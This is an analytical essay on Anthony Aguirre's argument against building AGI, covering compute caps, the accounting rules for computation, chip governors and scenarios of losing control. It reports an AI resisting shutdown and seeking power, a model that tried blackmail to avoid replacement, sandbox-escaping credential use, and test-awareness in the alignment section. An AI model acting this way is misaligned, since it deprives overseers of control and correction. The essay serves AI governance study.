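# Anthony Aguirre's case for closing the gates to AGI, 2023 to 2025

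## The essay and its versions

In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that humanity should not build AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, and describes what it could build instead. He published the first version in November 2023, revised it in September 2024, and rewrote it under its present title in March 2025. All three versions compare certain levels of AI capability to gates that people can still decide to keep shut.

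Aguirre is a professor of physics at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, mainly AI. He was its executive director when the 2025 version appeared, and FLI has since introduced him as its CEO. He also co-founded Metaculus, a site where people forecast future events. Filan (2025) introduced him on the podcast AXRP as the man behind both organisations.

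In March 2023 FLI published an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The laboratories carried on, and Aguirre wrote the first version of his essay in the months that followed. A comment he posted as aaguirre on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, helps explain how he got from the letter to the essay. He said that a pause should end only once developers have shown that the risk is gone, and that nobody should presume this will happen. He had little faith in pauses that companies impose on themselves, because competition would push them to resume as soon as they could, so he thought the limit had to come from outside, through regulation or oversight. He presented all this as what the letter already asked for. That is a strong reading of a letter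 best known for proposing a six-month pause, but the position he described is very close to that of the essay, which sets no end date.

Aguirre already believed before the letter that rival powers can agree to hold back. When he argued for limits on autonomous weapons, he wrote that the point was to show that states can agree on something their militaries care about, and he thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better precedent than the landmine treaty. He used to sound less settled about AGI. Defending an FLI contest to imagine plausible worlds with AGI, he denied that economically transformative AI must bring catastrophe within five years and said it was very difficult to put accurate probabilities on the scenarios.

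The essay gives Aguirre's own views, as he says in the earlier text. In the *Acknowledgements* of Keep The Future Human, he repeats that readers should not take it as the official position of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), though he adds that the two are compatible. In practice the essay is close to FLI. Co-founders Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn commented on the manuscript, and within days of the 2025 release the institute released a podcast episode about it, *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025).

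### Training, inference and FLOP

Aguirre's proposals depend on counting the arithmetic that computers do. A model such as GPT-4 is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a computer runs the network on an example, scores the output, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the score, and adjusts the weights to raise it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The score depends on the probability the network gave to the right answer, which is the correct label for a network that labels images and the next token (a word or fragment of a word) for a language model. Inference is running the finished network to get an output.

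A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The same chip can be up to ten times faster with low-precision numbers than with high-precision ones, so Aguirre standardises on 16-bit arithmetic. A total in FLOP measures how much work a job took, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a machine works. The two are easy to confuse, but they differ in the same way as distance and speed.

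Aguirre estimates that training the leading models of early 2025 took 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP (10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros), with GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25. He reckons that everyone on Earth, each doing one calculation every five seconds nonstop, would need around a billion years to do that much computation. The RTX 4090, a top consumer graphics card when he wrote the first version, runs at about 330 trillion FLOP/s. One such card would take roughly 1,900 years to do GPT-4's training computation.

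Running a model takes far less computation than training it. The original GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion FLOP per token, and Aguirre assumes that keeping up with human thought takes about seven tokens a second. That comes to about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, within his range of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for matching the speed at which people process text. He calls the estimate very rough, and the requirement was already falling when he wrote. He cites an Nvidia brochure that implies only 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s for Llama 405B, a later Meta model of comparable ability.

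However, OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which all appeared after the first version of the essay, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so each question takes much more computation at inference. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which human experts average 70%, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o scored 56%, o1 78% and o3 88%. Some of that improvement comes from extra training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. Still, developers could now make a trained model more capable by using more computation each time they ran it.

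Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a reasoning test whose puzzles take a competent person perhaps 10 to 100 seconds. To match that person's pace, a computer would need about 10^20 FLOP/s. In his main text he says such reasoning takes hundreds or thousands of times more computation, but 10^20 FLOP/s is at least ten thousand times his range for plain text. The estimates are rough enough that either multiple could be right. Anyone who counted only training computation would miss this part of a system's capability. Aguirre had proposed limits from the start on both the total computation that goes into a network and the speed at which it runs.

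### Three versions of the argument

Aguirre posted the first version, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, on the preprint servers arXiv and SSRN in November 2023. He argues that humanity should choose not to develop "superhuman general-purpose AI", and he ends with the words "Not now, perhaps not ever." He says that AI that competes with people across a broad range of tasks already exists, and that nobody needs AI that people cannot compete with. He places a single Gate between the two. He would keep it closed mainly with a cap on computation, first verified in the United States and later extended by international agreement.

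Aguirre proposed a looser set of remedies for AI that stays short of the Gate: strong restrictions on the public release of powerful models, laws against machines that impersonate people, some kind of universal basic income or assets, and AI assistants that owe loyalty to their users before the companies that supply them. He thought the risks of such systems were "probably manageable", given will and coordination. But he acknowledged that enough permitted networks, carefully connected, might together amount to the superhuman system that the Gate was meant to keep out. In this version he did not propose making developers liable for the harm their systems cause.

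The second version followed in September 2024 under the shorter title *Close the Gates* and kept the same thesis. Aguirre presented it on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, in a short note titled *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. He singled out one addition, a table of the capabilities that current AI lacked and how developers might supply them. The table makes the claim that superhuman AI is near easier to test, because readers can check which of those capabilities AI has since gained. He also said he was thinking of expanding the paper, or of distilling and repackaging it for different audiences.

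Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, is 62 pages long, more than twice the length of the 2023 original. Its website offers a ten-minute executive summary alongside the full text, which takes two to three hours to read. The paper makes seven main points, up from six in 2023. The opening chapters explain what kinds of AI there are, the middle ones why AGI may come soon and what might follow, and the later ones how to prevent it and what to build instead. Appendixes cover compute accounting, an example of how governments could close the gates, the details of liability, and tiered safety standards.

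Aguirre still argues that humanity should keep the gates to AGI and superintelligence closed, and now adds that it should put its effort into "Tool AI", powerful systems that stay under human control. He still proposes caps on computation, but legal liability, absent in 2023, is now central, together with licensing.

| Version | Title | What should stay unbuilt | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* | Superhuman general-purpose AI, behind one Gate | Computation caps as the first and main measure |
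| September 2024 | *Close the Gates* | The same | A table of capabilities that AI still lacked |
| March 2025 | *Keep the Future Human* | AGI and superintelligence, behind several gates | A definition of AGI that includes autonomy; liability and licensing; Tool AI as the alternative |

SSRN shows the 2025 title and text on a record dated 17 November 2023, so a citation to "Aguirre 2023" may refer to either of two rather different works. For instance, the objection that he relies on computation caps alone is a fair criticism of the 2023 text but a poor one of the 2025 text.

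### What AGI means in the essay

AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, but people use the term in many ways. Aguirre mentions leaked documents that reportedly show OpenAI and Microsoft defining it in a contract as AI that would make OpenAI $100 billion. He also objects to "human level". People differ enormously in how well they do any given mental task, so there is no single level to reach. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and a machine can be far ahead of people on some while lagging on others.

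Aguirre ranks AI systems by capability, starting with narrow AI, which is trained for one task or family of tasks. A chess program may find moves that no human could predict, but it can only play chess. General-purpose AI handles many tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. He calls it human-competitive when it works at about the level of an average person, and gives o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, as examples. Expert-competitive AI does most tasks at the level of a human expert but has limited autonomy. Full AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can also learn new skills and apply what it knows to new fields. No single person can do this, and Aguirre compares full AGI to a large group of top experts working together. Superintelligence far outperforms even large groups of experts.

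Aguirre's bar for AGI is much higher than in everyday usage, where the term often means something like a competent colleague. A reader who takes "no AGI" to mean "nothing as good as a person" will think Aguirre wants to forbid more than he does.

He also defines AGI by three properties that match its initials: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how much a system acts without outside input or oversight. It ranges from a passive tool, which supplies information and leaves its user to act, to an agent that pursues a goal largely by itself. Generality is the range of tasks a system can take on, and intelligence is how well it does them. AGI in this sense has a high degree of all three, a combination Aguirre calls the triple intersection.

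Aguirre's two definitions of AGI do not quite fit together. The first defines full AGI by its place on the ladder and equates it with "super-human general-purpose AI", the phrase from 2023, in a sentence that does not mention autonomy. The second, the triple intersection, requires autonomy. A system that answered any question better than the best experts but never acted on its own would therefore be AGI under the first definition but not the second. Aguirre probably means the second, since his abstract describes AGI as "smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI". If so, he has narrowed his target since 2023, and some very capable systems that the old wording would have ruled out could now qualify as tools.

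### How much discussion the essay drew

The essay drew little response on the forums where people argue most about AGI. Aguirre asked for reactions and possible improvements in his LessWrong post, which shows no comments, and there seems to be no thread there about the essay under either of its other two titles. His EA Forum account does not list the essay among its posts. The essay appeared on that forum mainly through an announcement of the Keep The Future Human *Creative Contest*, which offered more than $100,000 in prizes for videos, games and other digital media that would spread its ideas. Aguirre and colleagues at FLI were to judge the entries, which were due by 30 November 2025.

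The silence is weak evidence about the quality of the argument, because readers of both forums had already been through the debate over the pause letter, and many may have felt they knew the case. But the essay never got the line-by-line criticism that Aguirre had invited and that these forums often give to proposals about AI risk.

The campaign site, Keep The Future Human, now advertises Aguirre's later essay *Control Inversion*, which argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power from the people who build them. He has also written *A Better Path for AI*, a series on how to steer the industry away from its races to replace people.

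## Why Aguirre thinks AGI should not be built

Aguirre spreads his case against AGI over several chapters, but it comes down to four premises:

1. On their present course, companies will build AGI within a few years.
2. AGI will lead to superintelligence.
3. People could not control a superintelligence.
4. Waiting costs little compared with a mistake that nobody can undo.

Aguirre concludes that humanity must not build AGI under present circumstances. In *Keep the Future Human* he writes that AGI might go well if its makers build it carefully and keep it under control, many parties agree on how to govern it, and it never develops into superintelligence. He thinks the current race rules this out. He also grants that autonomous AI at about the level of human experts could be manageable, since the world already more or less manages many clever and wilful people. Much of his case therefore depends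 on the claim that AGI would not stay at that level.

Part of Aguirre's case does not depend on superintelligence. He lists twelve ways in which AGI would damage society even if it never went further, among them mass unemployment, companies more powerful than states, and fake media so common that nobody can tell what is real. He sees a serious problem wherever AGI would allow one of these harms on a new scale, someone would gain from it, and no institution would prevent it. Safeguards inside the models would do little to prevent most of these harms, which come from permitted and profitable uses. In a July 2025 interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (2025), he said that this kind of damage worries him more than a sudden rogue AI does. His core fear is that AI will intensify an economy that already optimises for simple things like attention and revenue. Someone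 who doubts that superintelligence is coming still has to answer this argument, though it supports strict regulation at least as well as it supports a ban.

### How soon, and how far

Aguirre reported in March 2025 that forecasters with good track records gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five. He took the figures from Metaculus, whose definitions of AGI may differ from his own, which is very demanding.

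In a table of missing capabilities, Aguirre took each ability in which AI trailed human experts and estimated how likely developers were to supply it by scaling up current techniques, by adding other known techniques, or by inventing new ones. For reasoning, he put the chance that scaling would suffice at 10% in 2024. In 2025 he put it at 95%, with 5% for each of the alternatives. The 2025 figures add up to 105%, so he can't have meant them very precisely. Reasoning improved because developers trained models to work through long chains of steps, which is more than making the same model bigger. By 2025 that method was itself a current technique, which probably explains much of the jump, so the jump doesn't show that he was badly wrong in 2024.

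He expected the other gaps, including planning, continual learning and originality, to close too, because AI already had each ability to some degree and known techniques would probably improve it. He thought that autonomy lagged most and that companies were putting vast resources into it. Autonomy has since improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That is still well short of AGI as Aguirre defines it, but it is the kind of progress he predicted.

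The step from AGI to superintelligence depends on AI improving itself. Aguirre expects AGI to design better hardware, software and training methods, and by definition to do this better than people. He sees no barrier at the human level that would stop the process. He thinks a runaway is likely once AI matches human AI researchers, and says it has arguably begun.

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent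 human one they had not seen. The better of two models achieved 15% of the human method's gain, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026).

AI does a good deal of the research, and no runaway is visible. This is evidence against Aguirre's remark that one has arguably begun, but it is weaker evidence about what happens later. If AI did half of a research project instantly, people would still have to do the other half, so the project would go at most twice as fast. At 90% the limit would be tenfold, and at 100% human work would no longer set a limit. Progress could therefore look ordinary until AI did nearly all the work. Automation could also stall for years at 90% if the remaining work is deciding which questions are worth asking.

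### Four ways to lose control

In the 2023 text, Aguirre described four ways people would lose control of AI beyond the Gate. He kept all four in 2025, when he added most of the examples.

Nobody knows how to make an AI system care about what people want. Developers can reward good behaviour, but a system that cares and one that only acts as if it cares may behave identically during training. Aguirre compares the second kind to a psychopath who knows what others consider right and does it when it suits him. Such a system could be dangerous without hating anyone, because almost any goal, even "reduce pollution", is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. A capable agent therefore has reason to seek power and resist shutdown. Companies that only want profit lobby against regulation for much the same reason.

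Full obedience and full benevolence also conflict. ChatGPT refuses to help a user mix a poison, and would refuse an OpenAI employee too. That is arguably good, but it is also disobedience. If a system obeys every order, it will do harm when its master is bad. If it always does what it thinks best, it will sometimes disobey even a good master. The logic is sound, but the conclusion is modest, since employees also refuse a few orders and their employers still control them well enough.

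Aguirre also thinks people could lose control by delegating decisions to AGI, without anyone seizing power. He imagines a chief executive whose competitors use AGI to make faster and better decisions. She gets one too, and its advice is so consistently good that her job eventually consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". A military commander would be in the same position. No single step is a mistake, since anyone who refuses to delegate loses to those who don't. This seems the hardest of the four to answer, because better alignment only makes people more willing to delegate.

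His remaining route begins with a system that someone *can* control. Such a system would threaten its owner's rivals, some of whom have nuclear weapons, and they would try to steal or destroy it. Aguirre thinks no existing institution could house such a project without inviting attack, because the AI would also threaten everyone if it got out of control.

### How a race could end

In 2025 he developed that last point into an argument about races, which he says have only four possible endings.

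- **Someone stops the race**, by agreement or by force from outside. No racer can afford to stop alone, so this takes a government in the case of companies, and a treaty in the case of countries.
- **One side wins.** Getting AGI first isn't enough for this, because the winner must also keep everyone else from getting it. Aguirre goes through the ways it might do so. Military superiority means war, cyberattacks mean escalation and then war, and he dismisses persuading or buying out all the others as fantasy.
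- **The racers destroy each other's capacity to race.** This might start with sabotage of training runs or attacks on chip factories, and he thinks it would probably become a catastrophic war.
- **Several racers reach superintelligence at about the same time.** They have hurried, so they have neglected control, and the AI wins. If they do keep control, several hostile powers now hold it, and war is likely again.

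The exercise is meant to show that nobody would choose any ending but the first. Aguirre finds some hope in the Cold War. Once the United States and the Soviet Union understood that nuclear winter would ruin an attacker even if the other side did not retaliate, they saw that they were in a suicide race and agreed to cut their arsenals.

The list may leave out a stable stand-off. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, discusses Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal in which each power deters the others from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. If the threat works, nobody carries it out and the race stalls without a treaty or a war. Deterrence works only if each side can see what the others are building and can damage it without setting off a worse conflict. Aguirre expects sabotage to escalate because everyone would believe their survival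 was at stake. The nuclear record offers some support for both views, since deterrence has held for decades but has come close to failing more than once.

### The slow executive and the fern

Aguirre argues that control of a superintelligence would fail even if nobody attacked and the AI meant well. He asks the reader to imagine running a large company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. During a one-hour meeting, each employee would get through 100 hours of work. Even perfectly loyal staff would have to decide nearly everything without asking.

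Greenberg objected on Clearer Thinking that the genie in the stories is immensely powerful, yet serves whoever holds the lamp. Aguirre replied by imagining that he thought a thousand times faster than Greenberg and had orders to invent a fusion reactor. If he asked how big it should be, the wait for an answer would feel like hours or days, so he would guess, and keep guessing as more questions came up. The genie would likewise obey the wish but make all the decisions about how to carry it out.

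The difference goes beyond speed. Aguirre writes that a person in charge of a superintelligence would be like a fern in charge of General Motors. Writing "do what the fern wants" into the company's bylaws would make no difference, because a fern has no view on almost anything a car company does. The computer scientist Conitzer makes a similar comparison in *Ant aligned humans*. He wrote imaginary memoirs of people aligned in various ways with the interests of ants, and found no version that looked completely satisfactory from the ants' side. He argues that a superintelligence would have options that human concepts barely fit. People, however, can say what they want and object when they don't get it, which is a relevant difference from ferns and ants.

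### Ashby's law

Aguirre intends the fern comparison as more than an illustration, and says that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact". His main support is the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. In Aguirre's rough version, a control system needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom.

Variety means the number of different states something can be in. Suppose one of six disturbances, numbered 0 to 5, hits a system. A controller detects which one and picks a response, also a number, and the outcome is the disturbance minus the response. The aim is to make the outcome vary as little as possible.

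| Responses available | Fewest different outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0 only | 6 |
| 0 or 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 0 to 5 | 1 |

With three responses, for instance, the controller can turn disturbances 0, 1 and 2 into outcome 0, and 3, 4 and 5 into outcome 3, but it can't reduce the number of outcomes below two. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To keep the outcome at a single value, the controller needs at least as many responses as disturbances.

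Now suppose the controller only has to keep the outcome even. It can subtract 0 from even disturbances and 1 from odd ones, and these two responses are enough even for six million disturbances. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room comfortable with two settings, on and off, although the air in the room has too many possible states to count. Ashby's law requires a controller to have enough variety to protect the variables that matter, but not to match the whole system, so Aguirre's paraphrase is too strong. If people needed only to keep a superintelligence from doing a few specific things, the law alone would not rule that out.

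Aguirre could make the better argument that a hostile superintelligence, unlike the air in a room with a thermostat, would look for ways around its controls. A single off switch provides enough variety to stop a machine if people know when to press it and pressing it works, but a hostile superintelligence would attack both conditions. People may also want to protect many things, and some, such as their ability to keep running their own affairs, are more complex than the fairly simple goal that nobody dies. These are good reasons for worry, but they rest on assumptions about what the AI would want and how well it could deceive. Whether a weaker mind can manage a stronger one therefore depends on the two minds and their situation rather than on a general law.

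A controller can also add to its variety by using other machines, and AI companies hope to do this by having each generation of AI help align the next. Aguirre responds by extending his fern analogy. A first-grader charmed by the fern writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover seems to work, but what the company does depends on how much its executives and shareholders happen to care about ferns, and hardly at all on the instructions.

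### *Control Inversion*

Aguirre returned to this subject in *Control Inversion*, which had recently come out when Clark (2025) wrote about it in *Import AI 435* on 17 November 2025. He defines "meaningful human control" by five requirements: people can understand what the system is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that a superintelligence would not meet them, for three reasons. People would be trying to control an opponent that is faster and more strategic than they are. Even with perfect alignment, the gap in speed and complexity would make control impossible or meaningless. And competition would keep developers from taking the precautions that control requires.

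Aguirre also returns to the executive, who now lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of a rapidly growing company, so the company gets through ten working weeks while the executive sleeps for a night. In the retelling by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, well-meaning staff find ways to route decisions around a boss who is hardly ever available, until the company more or less runs itself. Clark called the analogy "quite persuasive" and said the warnings are harder to rebut now that problems Aguirre and others predicted are turning up in deployed systems. His admission is notable because his company builds such systems, though Aguirre could be right about the misbehaviour and still be wrong that control is impossible.

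*Control Inversion* mainly adds precision. Aguirre separates control from alignment and asks developers to explain how they would keep control. His list of requirements also makes it easier to disagree with him. A reader who would settle for firm limits and a working off switch might accept a system that nobody fully understands. To persuade that reader, Aguirre has to show that developers can't meet even these easier requirements. He recommends no policies in the paper. He also concedes that developers might, in theory, reach controlled superintelligence by expanding formally verified systems gradually and with extreme care, though they would have to reverse most current practice.

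Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proved that no test of whether a highly expressive AGI is safe can be free of errors, complete and fast enough to use. The result fits Aguirre's view, but it applies only to complete tests, which must approve every safe system. A cautious regulator can instead reject any system that comes without a proof of safety, including many that are in fact safe. The theorem also does not rule out building one particular system so that engineers can prove things about it.

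### Is alignment as hard as he says?

Some researchers expect alignment to be fairly tractable. Developers have advantages over an AI system that no employer has over an employee: they can read every weight, rerun the same situation thousands of times, and retrain whatever behaves badly. Greenberg suggested that more capable systems may also be easier to control because they better anticipate what people value. Aguirre agreed that they understand people better, but saw less reason to think they care more. He pointed out that the failures theorists had predicted were growing as models improved. In one test by Anthropic, a model that learned of a plan to replace it tried to blackmail a developer.

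He said that in July 2025, and the trend has since become less clear. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Anthropic's new model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But it also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Aguirre would distrust good behaviour from a system that suspects a test. He is more optimistic about alignment than about control. He told Greenberg that models seem to grow more coherent in their ethics as they improve, and he hopes they might settle on principles compatible with human survival.

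The EA Forum essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* questions a different assumption, that powerful AI would subjugate or destroy people. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory, where powerful agents often settle into other arrangements. Aguirre partly allows for this, writing that a world of uncontrolled AI might turn out to be good for people, but it wouldn't be theirs. But the arrangements in the essay hold between agents that are each powerful, and Aguirre thinks people would no longer be powerful.

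Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), challenge the assumption that AI progress will end in superintelligence. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones, and they think that how quickly people and organisations change will govern AI's effects. If they are right, society has time to adapt, and its most neglected defence is resilience.

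Aguirre's delegation argument is the natural reply, since organisations that adapt slowly lose out to competitors. But he accepts part of their view. In an earlier version of *Keep the Future Human*, he noted that even very good inventions often take far longer to deploy than people hope, unless people let the AI take charge of deployment too. The chasm they describe is a stronger objection to his case. A runaway requires AI to be good at open-ended research, and Epoch AI's results suggest that it was still weak at this in autumn 2026.

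### What waiting costs

In his earlier text, Aguirre also argued for waiting if the danger is real but uncertain. Almost everyone will still get the rewards if humanity waits until it can build superhuman AI safely, he wrote, but if it rushes, it could lose everything.

"Almost everyone" leaves out the people who would die during the delay. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. If AGI would have saved all of them, a ten-year delay would mean the deaths of about 7% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than seven percentage points. The required reduction is smaller if AGI would prevent only some of those deaths, as seems likely, and much smaller for anyone who also counts future generations. But it grows with the length of the delay, and Aguirre sets no end date.

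Aguirre lists cures for disease, the reversal of ageing and clean energy among the things the builders of superintelligence hope for, and he thinks these would do far more good than harm. He asks only whether getting them sooner justifies the risk, and he expects narrow systems like AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to deliver many of them anyway. A guest in a podcast episode that Reed wrote up argued that a pause need not halt economic growth, because society could spend years learning to use the models it already has.

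The comparison between waiting and rushing also assumes that everybody waits. If one country waits while another goes ahead, the first gives up the benefits and still faces the risk.

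## Limits on computation

Aguirre's main defence against superintelligence is the compute cap, a limit on both total computation and speed. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* he gives three reasons for limiting computation rather than capability. Models have reliably become more capable as developers have used more computation to train them. Auditors can count operations with little ambiguity if the rules for counting are good. The hardware also comes from very few firms. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the chips, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design them. He compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

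A cap would not affect most electronics. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim, who studies the regulation of AI hardware, points out that export controls cover the chips that data centres use to train AI. The chips in tanks and rockets are more like the one in a washing machine.

Aguirre cites Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training compute thresholds* (2024), which defended computation as the best available measure for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, though an imperfect proxy for risk. They wanted a threshold to trigger tests and risk assessments, and warned against using it alone to decide what a developer must do. Aguirre's plan includes such a threshold, above which developers must report. His cap goes further than they recommended, because it prohibits anything above it regardless of test results.

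### How the limits rose

In 2023 Aguirre used N and M as placeholders for the limits on the total amount and speed of computation, though he discussed particular values as possible thresholds. He later chose specific values, and then raised them.

| Version | Total computation | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open; 10^25 FLOP discussed | Open; 10^16 FLOP/s discussed |
| 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP/s |
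| 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The figures rose from the scale of a human life in 2023 to that of a data centre in 2025. Very rough estimates put the brain's speed at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, and a machine running at 10^16 FLOP/s for thirty years would do about 10^25 operations. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the 2025 speed limit is equivalent to about 100,000 of them. At full speed, they would do 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months.

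He also equates 10^18 FLOP/s with 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, worth about $5 million. At that price, enough chips to reach the speed limit would cost about $500 million. But this equivalence makes a B200 ten times as fast as an H100, probably because it assumes lower-precision arithmetic. A regulator would need to decide how to convert between precisions before it could translate the limit into a number of chips.

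The limit on total computation rose tenfold with each revision, while the limit on computing speed rose ten-thousandfold in a single revision. Reasoning models are probably the main reason for the increase in the speed limit. The new speed limit equals the speed Aguirre thought o3 needed to solve puzzles as fast as a person. Under the old limit, o3 would have needed between one and twelve days for each puzzle. The old limit was also very low for a rule about giant data centres, since ten H100s reach it.

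Aguirre also changed what the limit applies to. The earlier versions limit the speed of a given neural network. The 2025 version applies to a whole AI system, which may contain many connected networks and other software, so the limit has to be higher.

The cap also has a narrower purpose than in 2023, when it was Aguirre's main way to keep the Gate closed. In *Keep the Future Human* he calls it a blunt instrument that probably won't prevent dangerous AGI unless governments set it quite low. He relies mainly on liability and licensing to control AGI, and keeps the cap as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence. This is a real concession, because a limit of 10^27 FLOP allows about fifty times the computation that went into GPT-4, and nobody knows whether the danger starts above or below that line. Aguirre chose a figure above the computation used in any training run at the time, and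 said that a higher or lower one might turn out to be right.

### What the 2025 rules count

The accounting rules in the 2025 essay start from an output, such as an answer or a piece of code, and count every computation whose result, if different, could have changed that output. This includes running the model, training it and preparing its data. If some of the data came from another model, that model's training counts too, and so on through earlier models. The count stops where a person has made a significant change to the material.

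The rule prevents developers from using distillation to get around the cap. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, which transfers much of that model's ability with relatively little computation. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the distilled model took 3 × 10^26. The customary method counts only the 3 × 10^26 for the distilled model, so both models are under the cap. Aguirre's method adds the two figures, so the distilled model counts as 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP and exceeds the cap.

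Read literally, the rule would also apply to models that nobody distilled on purpose. Web text now includes a lot of unedited AI writing. If a developer's data contains passages from six models that each took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule would add 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to the new model's total before its own training starts. A workable standard would have to ignore small contributions, and regulators would have to decide how much AI-written text counts as small.

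The essay is inconsistent about what the total limit covers. The main text applies it to all the computation behind an output, including running the model, while the appendixes apply it only to training. The difference matters in practice only for long tasks. Under the main text's rule, a model that took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train would have 10^26 FLOP left, which it would use up in about twelve days at the speed limit. Under the appendixes' rule, it could work on the same task for years.

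Trial models that a developer trains and then discards "on the basis of human judgment" don't count. A company could therefore train fifty models at 9 × 10^26 FLOP each, keep the best, and report 9 × 10^26, although it had used 4.5 × 10^28. The best of fifty such models would probably be far weaker than one model trained with fifty times the computation, so the exemption doesn't make the cap useless. But it lets a rich company search for better methods at almost any scale, and better methods gradually weaken a cap. Some exemption is hard to avoid, since every new model builds on earlier experiments. The condition about human judgement may come to matter more than it did in 2025, because AI agents now do a growing share of this research, and on a literal reading the trials do count if an AI agent chooses which model to keep.

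### Many copies at once

Aguirre's rules seem to prevent a company from getting around the cap on each model by linking thousands of models together. If the models exchange messages and produce a joint result, all of their work counts towards the speed limit, because each model's work could have changed that result.

The limit would still let 25,000 cooperating copies of the original GPT-4 think at human speed, or more than 300,000 copies of the more efficient Llama 405B. If a system used as much computation to reason as o3 did on the puzzles it was tested on, the limit would allow only one copy at that speed. How strict the cap is therefore depends on how efficiently the models think, which the legal limit doesn't measure. On some problems, a small model with time to reason can outperform one fourteen times its size.

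A manager can also break up the count by reading each copy's work and substantially revising it before passing it on. Aguirre would probably welcome this, since he wants people deeply involved in what AI does. But inspectors would have to distinguish substantial revisions from superficial ones.

When a data centre serves unrelated customers, the answers it gives them don't affect each other, so by the strict definition the speeds of those computations shouldn't be added together. Aguirre suggests using the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation, which would put a large commercial service over the limit even if every customer used very little. The strict definition is better here, but much harder to check from outside.

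Aguirre evidently knew that reasoning models had complicated the plan. On the Future of Life Institute podcast of 13 March 2025, he and the host discussed how governments could coordinate a slowdown and monitor training runs, then spent ten minutes on whether reasoning models undermine efforts to regulate computation.

### Enforcement through chips

Aguirre wants AI chips to have protections like those in modern phones. Phones check that the software they install is approved, and owners can make a stolen phone unusable. Each AI chip would hold a secret cryptographic key that it could use to sign messages and check permissions, and a "governor" would decide what the chip may do. By default, the governor would be the company that sells the chips.

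The governor could license a certain amount of computation at a time, after which the chip would stop until it received a new licence. It could limit the size of a cluster by giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. It could also check a chip's location by timing a signed reply. Software cannot make the chip seem closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. Light travels about 600 kilometres in two milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

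Aguirre sets out a path from a request by one government to a worldwide limit:

1. The US government asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
2. Within about a year, US rules require companies to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chips in any fast-linked cluster that can reach 10^18 FLOP/s need regular permission from a remote governor.
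3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stay out.
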